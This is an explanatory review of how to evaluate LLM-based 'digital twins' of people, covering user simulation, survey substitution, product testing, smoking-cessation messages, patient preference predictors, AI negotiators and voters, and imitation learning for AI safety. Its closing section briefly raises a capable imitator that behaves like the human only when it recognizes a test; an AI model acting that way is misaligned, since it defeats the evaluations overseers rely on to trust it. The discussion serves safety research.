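In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) used training rather than a theory to discover what a description of a person should contain. Their model, UserRepGen-4B, reads a conversation between a user and an AI assistant and describes the user's task and behavior. Other models use that description to play the user, compare the result with the real conversation and identify what the description missed. UserRepGen-4B then learns to produce the improved description from the start.

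Across 700 conversations, simulations based on these descriptions scored 4.95 out of 10 for similarity to the real user, compared with 3.90 for simulations based on GPT-5.5's descriptions. Each description came from the conversation that the simulation had to recreate, so the test did not cover unseen conversations.

In a harder test, Mehri and colleagues used 147 people who had each had at least two conversations. They simulated each person in one conversation using a description of the person's behavior in another, which involved a different task. Even a description of the wrong person made the simulation much more realistic than no description, apparently because it stopped the model from acting like an assistant. A description of the right person made the simulation modestly more realistic still. The descriptions did contain some information specific to the person. Using them, GPT-5.4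 mini identified a person's other conversation among four candidates 51.0 percent of the time, compared with 44.2 percent when it had the full conversations and 25 percent for guessing.

Training also made the descriptions less psychological. It replaced broad terms such as "goal-oriented" with observable habits, such as adding requirements one at a time instead of stating them all at the start. The improvement thus came from better descriptions of what people do, which included little about why they do it.

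### Why a better prediction does not confirm the reasoning

Suppose a researcher adds a false note to Ruth's profile saying that she dislikes risk. She actually stays where she is because of her mother. Over the next year she gets ten offers, all from distant companies with uncertain prospects, and declines every one. Her twin declines seven of them without the note and all ten with it, so the false note raises its accuracy from 70 to 100 percent. A risky job nearby or a safe one far away would reveal the mistake, but the ten offers include neither.

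The procedure that Deng and colleagues used to choose traits keeps whatever raises accuracy, so it would keep this note. In one of their examples, a person's answers showed a strong dislike of mainstream brands, and a rule based on that dislike led the twin to decline a package of Great Value chicken wings. The person had also declined, while the twin with the full transcript had accepted. The rule shows how the twin reached its answer, but the person may have declined for a different reason, such as a full freezer.

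An added structure can also improve predictions even if none of it is true of the person. It may correct a general fault in the model, such as writing code that is too good for a beginner, or remove distracting text. Researchers can test for these effects by substituting another person's profile, as Mehri and colleagues did, or a different description of the same length, as Ye and colleagues did. The false note about Ruth could pass both tests, because it would improve predictions for her but not for people who like to move.

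To find the error, a researcher would need separate evidence about Ruth's reasoning, such as what she says when she thinks aloud about an offer. The researcher would also need to see how she decides on new offers where the rival accounts predict different decisions. None of these studies collected both for the people it modeled.

A failure to improve predictions also doesn't show that an account of how someone decides is wrong. The model may be unable to apply a correct account, or the raw record may already contain the same information. The decision-procedure profiles in the Chicago study may have added nothing because GPT-4.1 mini inferred them badly, the simulators used them poorly, or knowing what people value is enough to predict most of their purchases.

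## Which measure each use requires

A twin's user has to check for different things depending on which errors would do harm. An employer forecasting how many pharmacists will accept an offer can tolerate a twin that is wrong about Ruth, as long as errors about different people cancel out. A hospital deciding whether Ruth would want to be resuscitated needs the twin to predict her own choice correctly.

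### Replacing some of the answers in a study

Suppose a researcher wants to know the average raise for which pharmacists would move 200 miles. She can afford to ask 100 of them and has twins of those 100 and of 10,000 others. If she simply averaged the twins' answers, any bias they shared would go straight into her result. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference avoids this:

estimate = people's average − λ × (average for those people's twins − average for the other twins)

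Suppose the 100 pharmacists ask for an average of $20,000, their twins for $30,000 and the other twins for $31,000. The twins ask for far too much, but both twin averages share this bias, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The difference of $1,000 suggests that the 100 pharmacists were slightly easier to move than the rest. With λ at 1, the researcher adds the full $1,000 to the pharmacists' average and estimates $21,000. She sets λ lower if the twins are less informative, and sets it to 0 to ignore them.

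Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, use the term *statistical substitutability* for the extent to which twins can reduce the number of human answers a valid estimate requires. It depends on *r*, the correlation across people between the twins' answers and their humans' answers. In an ideal case, with unlimited twin predictions and *r* already known, *n* human answers are worth

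*n* ÷ (1 − *r*²)

At *r* = 0.20, about the average in the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, 100 human answers combined with the model's predictions give an estimate as precise as about 104 human answers alone. The equivalent number is 133 at *r* = 0.50 and 526 at *r* = 0.90. The reduction in variance is half as large if the researcher has only as many extra predictions as human answers.

In an experiment, *r* has to measure differences between people in the same condition. Otherwise, twins that predict the effect of the experiment would get a higher *r* even if they can't predict who responds more than others. Wang and colleagues calculated *r* this way for 12 experiments reconstructed from the Twin-2K-500 data, using the published twins built with GPT-4.1 mini. The table shows four of these experiments, with effects in standard deviations.

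| Experiment | Effect on people | Effect on twins | *r* | Ideal value of 100 human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 100 |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 | 100 |
| Myside bias | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 | 103 |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 | 107 |

The twins reproduced the framing effect well but gave no information about which people would answer above or below the average for their condition. They got the direction of the effect wrong in the proportion dominance experiment, yet they were more useful there than in any other. The median *r* across the 12 experiments was 0.028. Wang and colleagues conclude that behavioral fidelity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing the amount of human data needed.

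They also tested whether twins could compensate for recruiting only 90 percent of a study's planned participants. This requires an *r* of at least 0.316, because *r*² must be at least 0.1 to make up for the missing tenth. The twins did not make up the shortfall in any of the 500 simulations for each experiment.

The profiles may have had little to do with these tasks, so the researchers chose a second study in which each person's political party was clearly relevant. In 2020, Moore-Berg and colleagues had found that American Democrats and Republicans each believed the other side was about twice as hostile as it was. Wang and colleagues had six models predict the answers of the 1,056 participants. GPT-5.4 had the highest average *r*, 0.222, but Qwen 3.8 27B's predictions came closest to the size of the human misperceptions. The best setup reduced the variance of the estimates by 6.9 percent.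 Richer profiles helped some models and hurt others.

The twins were much more accurate when corrected with human answers than when used in place of them. The researchers used the original participants' answers to correct GPT-5.4's predictions for a second group of people. Correcting with 500 answers reduced the average gap between these predictions and the original human results from 26.5 to 3.7 points. But nobody had asked the second group the same questions, so the correction may not have been right for them.

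Hullman and colleagues report similarly modest gains in other studies. In one, researchers added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, and the combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. In two surveys that used 100 human responses each, the gain was up to 14 percent. Estimating the correction also takes human answers, and a researcher with enough of them may no longer need the twins.

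Skipping the correction is risky even when predictions are accurate. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which 90 percent of the predicted labels were right, but the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. This can happen when errors are related to what the researcher is studying. If twins overstate liberals' donations and understate conservatives' by the same amount, the difference between the groups is wrong even though the overall average is right.

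For this reason, Hullman and colleagues distinguish confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis, from exploratory research, which looks for hypotheses worth testing. Uncorrected twins can help a researcher find a confusing instruction or choose among designs, as long as the real study is then run with people. They can still mislead researchers during exploration. In one large replication project, up to 83 percent of effects that were not significant in people were significant in simulations, depending on the model.

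### Testing products and prices

Companies such as Simile and Aaru sell simulations of people to other businesses. A business that uses these simulations to set a price or choose a product usually cares about customers as a group, so the harmful errors are those that most of the simulated customers share.

To set a price, a business needs to know how much demand will fall as the price rises. Checking only that a model's simulated demand falls is therefore a weak test of whether it can stand in for consumers, though some market researchers have treated realistic reactions to price changes as evidence that it can. Suppose 100 customers buy a product at $10, and 90 would still buy it at $12. Raising the price would increase revenue from $1,000 to $1,080. If the model predicts that only 60 would still buy, it correctly predicts that demand will fall but forecasts revenue of $720, and the business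 wrongly keeps the old price.

Wang and colleagues cite research in which models' preferences differed materially from people's, although the models were still useful for suggesting hypotheses. They also cite a study that found that replacing human answers with uncorrected model answers could increase bias in conjoint analysis, a method for estimating how much buyers value each feature of a product.

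In new studies by Peng and colleagues, twins estimated group averages about as well as a survey of ten people would, which gives buyers a useful independent benchmark. A buyer could run a similar check by having the vendor commit to predictions about an unreleased product, then surveying real customers. The important measures would be the error in the average and whether the simulation ranked the options correctly.

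A business that wants to redesign a product also needs to know why customers reject it, so reasoning fidelity matters. The models that Pandey and Jajoo tested tended to repeat a sunscreen's selling points as customers' reasons, which would lead a business to keep the feature that puts people off.

### Choosing a message for one smoker

In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) tested twins for a more individual purpose, choosing text messages that help people stop smoking. They used data from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30, who had each rated ten messages, drawn at random from 124, for content quality, help in coping with cravings and help in quitting. Each twin received facts about one smoker and that smoker's ratings of seven messages, then predicted the ratings of the other three.

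On a five-point scale, the best twins predicted the smoker's exact rating 49 percent of the time for content, 45 percent for coping and 49 percent for quitting. Language models without the smoker's own ratings reached at most 39 percent, and two conventional statistical models at most 38 percent. When the researchers reduced the scale to negative, neutral and positive, the best twins were right 66 to 75 percent of the time.

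These comparisons don't show what the twins learned from the ratings. The statistical models were given each smoker's characteristics but not that smoker's ratings of other messages. Someone who calls nearly every message "very good" is easy to predict after seven ratings, so a program that repeated each smoker's most common rating might also do well, but Han and colleagues don't report that baseline.

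A messaging service has to know which messages a particular smoker would find most helpful. Knowing that he gives high ratings in general doesn't help it choose, so the relevant measure is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings across messages within one person, compared with choosing the most popular message. Han and colleagues showed that the messages with the highest predicted ratings earned better ratings than randomly chosen ones and came within half a point of the best possible selection. But they selected up to 25 messages at a time, more than any one smoker had rated, so they tested how well messages could be chosen for the group rather than for each smoker.

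A high rating also doesn't mean that a message works. Han and colleagues acknowledge that perceived effectiveness may not fully capture the effect on behavior and call for studies in real programs. A suitable trial would randomly assign smokers to receive either the messages their twins selected or those that work best on average, then count how many quit in each group. The same design would suit a twin that chooses between medical treatments. Each patient usually receives only one treatment, so nobody can check how the other would have worked for that patient, but a trial can show whether the twin's choices lead to better results overall.

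### Deciding for patients who cannot decide

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make an important medical decision when one is needed. A relative usually has to choose what the patient would have chosen. In studies using hypothetical scenarios, relatives got this wrong about a third of the time.

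In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from the survey answers of similar people. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version that uses a language model fine-tuned on material such as the patient's emails and medical records.

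The best evidence so far comes from conventional machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. It compared three models, which used demographic facts alone, information likely to be in medical records, and richer information about personal preferences. The most accurate model was right 70.6 percent of the time, and all three were more accurate than people's partners.

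Language models may not be the best tool for learning such preferences. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models 20 examples of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. The examples barely improved the models' predictions of that person's other decisions, while a small neural network fitted to the same examples was right 82 percent of the time.

Overall accuracy counts all errors equally, but failing to resuscitate someone who wanted it is usually irreversible. A hospital would therefore need separate error rates for patients who want resuscitation and patients who don't. It would also have to decide what counts as a correct prediction. A post on BMJ's blog lists several possible definitions for a resuscitation predictor, including the instruction in the patient's file, what the patient would have wanted, and what patient and doctor would have agreed on after discussing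 it.

Wishes can also change with illness. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences for end-of-life care unpredictably. If Ruth says in good health that she would refuse a ventilator, a twin that repeats her answer may be wrong about her once she is ill. Out-of-distribution consistency is therefore essential here. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) suggest comparing predictions with the wishes of people who are close to losing capacity and, where possible, asking the same people again after they recover. They admit that an illness may change what a recovered patient says.

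Ethicists disagree about whether an accurate prediction is enough to respect a patient's autonomy. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that it also requires understanding and applying the patient's own reasoning, because a prediction could be "accurate by pure chance." Suppose Ruth would refuse a ventilator because of how her father died, and her AI twin predicts this refusal because women her age usually refuse. On this view, following the twin would give Ruth the outcome she wanted without fully respecting her autonomy. Starke and Jox add that only another autonomous agent can fully respect someone's autonomy, so the twin would fall short however much its accuracy or reasoning improved. They also expect relatives to find it hard to overrule a predictor known to be more accurate than they are.

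Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment, even if nobody knows why. Relatives often predict a patient's wishes badly and may not know the reasons for them either. A model could also cite evidence, such as an old email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to live without being able to communicate. His family could then judge how much weight to give it. But the email may not have affected the model's recommendation.

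In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) distinguishes a prediction's accuracy from its justification. A prediction is justified, in her sense, when it rests on the patient's own expressed values. If the patient's records include a relevant statement, she argues, the family should read it directly, with its date and context. Fine-tuning removes that context, so the model can't distinguish a joke from a considered wish. If there is no such statement, the model relies on what people in general prefer but still sounds like the patient. She proposes a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word.

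Marchegiani's argument is strong when a patient has said something clear, but she gives too little weight to the many small clues a model might combine. The interview twins that Park and colleagues built, for example, beat demographic twins even on questions whose answers people had neither stated nor implied. Those were survey questions, though, and the advantage may have come from correlations between traits, which she doesn't accept as justification.

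Funer and Hempeler object to relying on predictions for another reason, which is that even a perfect prediction is not a decision by the patient. An advance directive, a document in which people set out their wishes in case they lose the capacity to make decisions, is both evidence of what they want and a decision they have made. Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may help when there is no directive, but they would put at least as much effort into helping people write directives as into predictors.

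The underlying question in this dispute is whether a proxy should only obtain the result the patient would have chosen or also reach it in a way the patient would accept. People may differ on this, and they could state their preference in advance. If Ruth cares only about the result, her twin needs a low rate of serious errors and predictions that stay accurate after she becomes ill. If she also cares about the grounds for the decision, the twin also needs reasoning fidelity, and the reasons it states must be the ones that produce its output.

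If people used a system while they could still make their own decisions, they could correct its reasons. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a National University of Singapore prototype that learns a person's priorities from scenarios and shows which values drive each recommendation. An early version agreed with participants 86.7 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but a stronger test would be to predict choices that people make without seeing the recommendation.

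### Negotiating and voting for someone

A twin that negotiates for Ruth shouldn't always do what she would do. If she tends to accept the first offer, a perfect copy of her would accept it too, even though she might prefer a representative that held out for more. The twin needs an accurate model of how much she values salary, distance and free time, and of which terms she would never accept. The best test is whether she endorses the agreement after seeing the alternatives.

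People may want control as well as good terms. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 200 people did better with an AI delegate that acted for them, but preferred an AI advisor that left the decisions to them. The size of the delegate's advantage is uncertain. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared advisors, coaches and delegates in negotiations among several parties. Groups assigned delegates scored 0.084 higher than groups without AI, which averaged 0.537, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons.

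An AI agent that represents someone in a public decision may face arguments that the person has never heard. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents based on people's views deliberate on their behalf. Suppose Ruth opposes a new road, and another agent shows that the road would halve ambulance times to her mother's house. Ruth's agent has to predict whether this would change her mind. Testing whether an agent can predict people's answers before a debate doesn't measure this ability, which GPT-4o largely lacked in the *HugAgent* study.

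Someone might also want a representative who sometimes votes differently than they would. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) had a model predict votes on policy proposals from written profiles of voters. As a "delegate," the model followed the voter's preferences, while as a "trustee" it considered the voter's long-term interests, which could change the vote. Matching Ruth's own vote is the right standard for a delegate but not for a trustee, who may have good reason to vote differently.

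People may also shape what their AI representatives know about them. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) analyzes how group members might strategically reveal preferences to these representatives. If a committee averages its members' proposals, someone who wants a budget of $60,000 may try to pull the average up by telling her representative she wants $100,000. The representative would then carry out her tactic but misreport her preference, and comparing its proposal with her stated views would not reveal the problem.

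### Imitating a trusted human

Some proposals for keeping powerful AI systems safe involve training them to imitate what a trusted human would do in their place, instead of giving them a goal that they might pursue in harmful ways. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei extend this idea to questions too hard for one person. A human works as a team with copies of a model, splitting each question into easier parts for the copies to answer, and the model learns to predict the team's answers. As the model improves, the team can answer harder questions.

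The most dangerous errors would occur in situations the training data doesn't cover, especially if the system acts quickly and on a large scale. Out-of-distribution consistency is therefore the central measure. Accuracy on familiar decisions is a poor substitute, partly because small errors can lead to unfamiliar situations.

Suppose an imitator departs from the human in one of every 1,000 decisions in familiar situations, and a task takes 100 decisions. If errors did not affect later decisions, we would expect 0.1 errors per task. But the first error may lead to a situation that the human would never have caused and that the imitator has no training for. If every later decision were then wrong too, we would expect about 4.9 errors. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves that the expected loss can grow with the square of the number of decisions. Centaur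 had a related weakness. It predicted people's next choices well but behaved unlike them when it played whole sessions alone.

One remedy is for the imitator to ask for help when it is unsure. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe an imitator that considers several plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, and another gives them 60 and 40 percent, the imitator takes the first action 60 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. The remaining 30 percent of the time, it asks the human. Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator is unlikely to cause events the human would have been very unlikely to cause, and that it asks for help less and less often.

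Their guarantee covers only the probabilities of actions, so the imitator doesn't have to reach its decisions as the human does. But the guarantee assumes that one of the candidate models describes the human correctly and that the human is available to answer. A developer who can't rely on those assumptions has more reason to want mechanistic fidelity, because no one can test every situation and a capable system might imitate the human only when it recognizes a test. Evidence about what drives its decisions could expose such a system, although the tools Karvonen and colleagues tested did little to help find it.

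If Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to imitators, an imitator that matches a person under enough changes would need an approximate causal model of that person. The two approaches would then be closer than they seem, and would disagree in practice about whether developers can run enough tests to rely on behavior alone.

In some situations there is no human behavior to match. For example, nobody has worked alongside thousands of copies of herself, so there is no record of how a trusted person behaves in that position. She might also handle it badly, and a perfect imitator would repeat her mistakes. Developers would therefore have to judge whether the system's decisions were good, as well as whether she would have made them.
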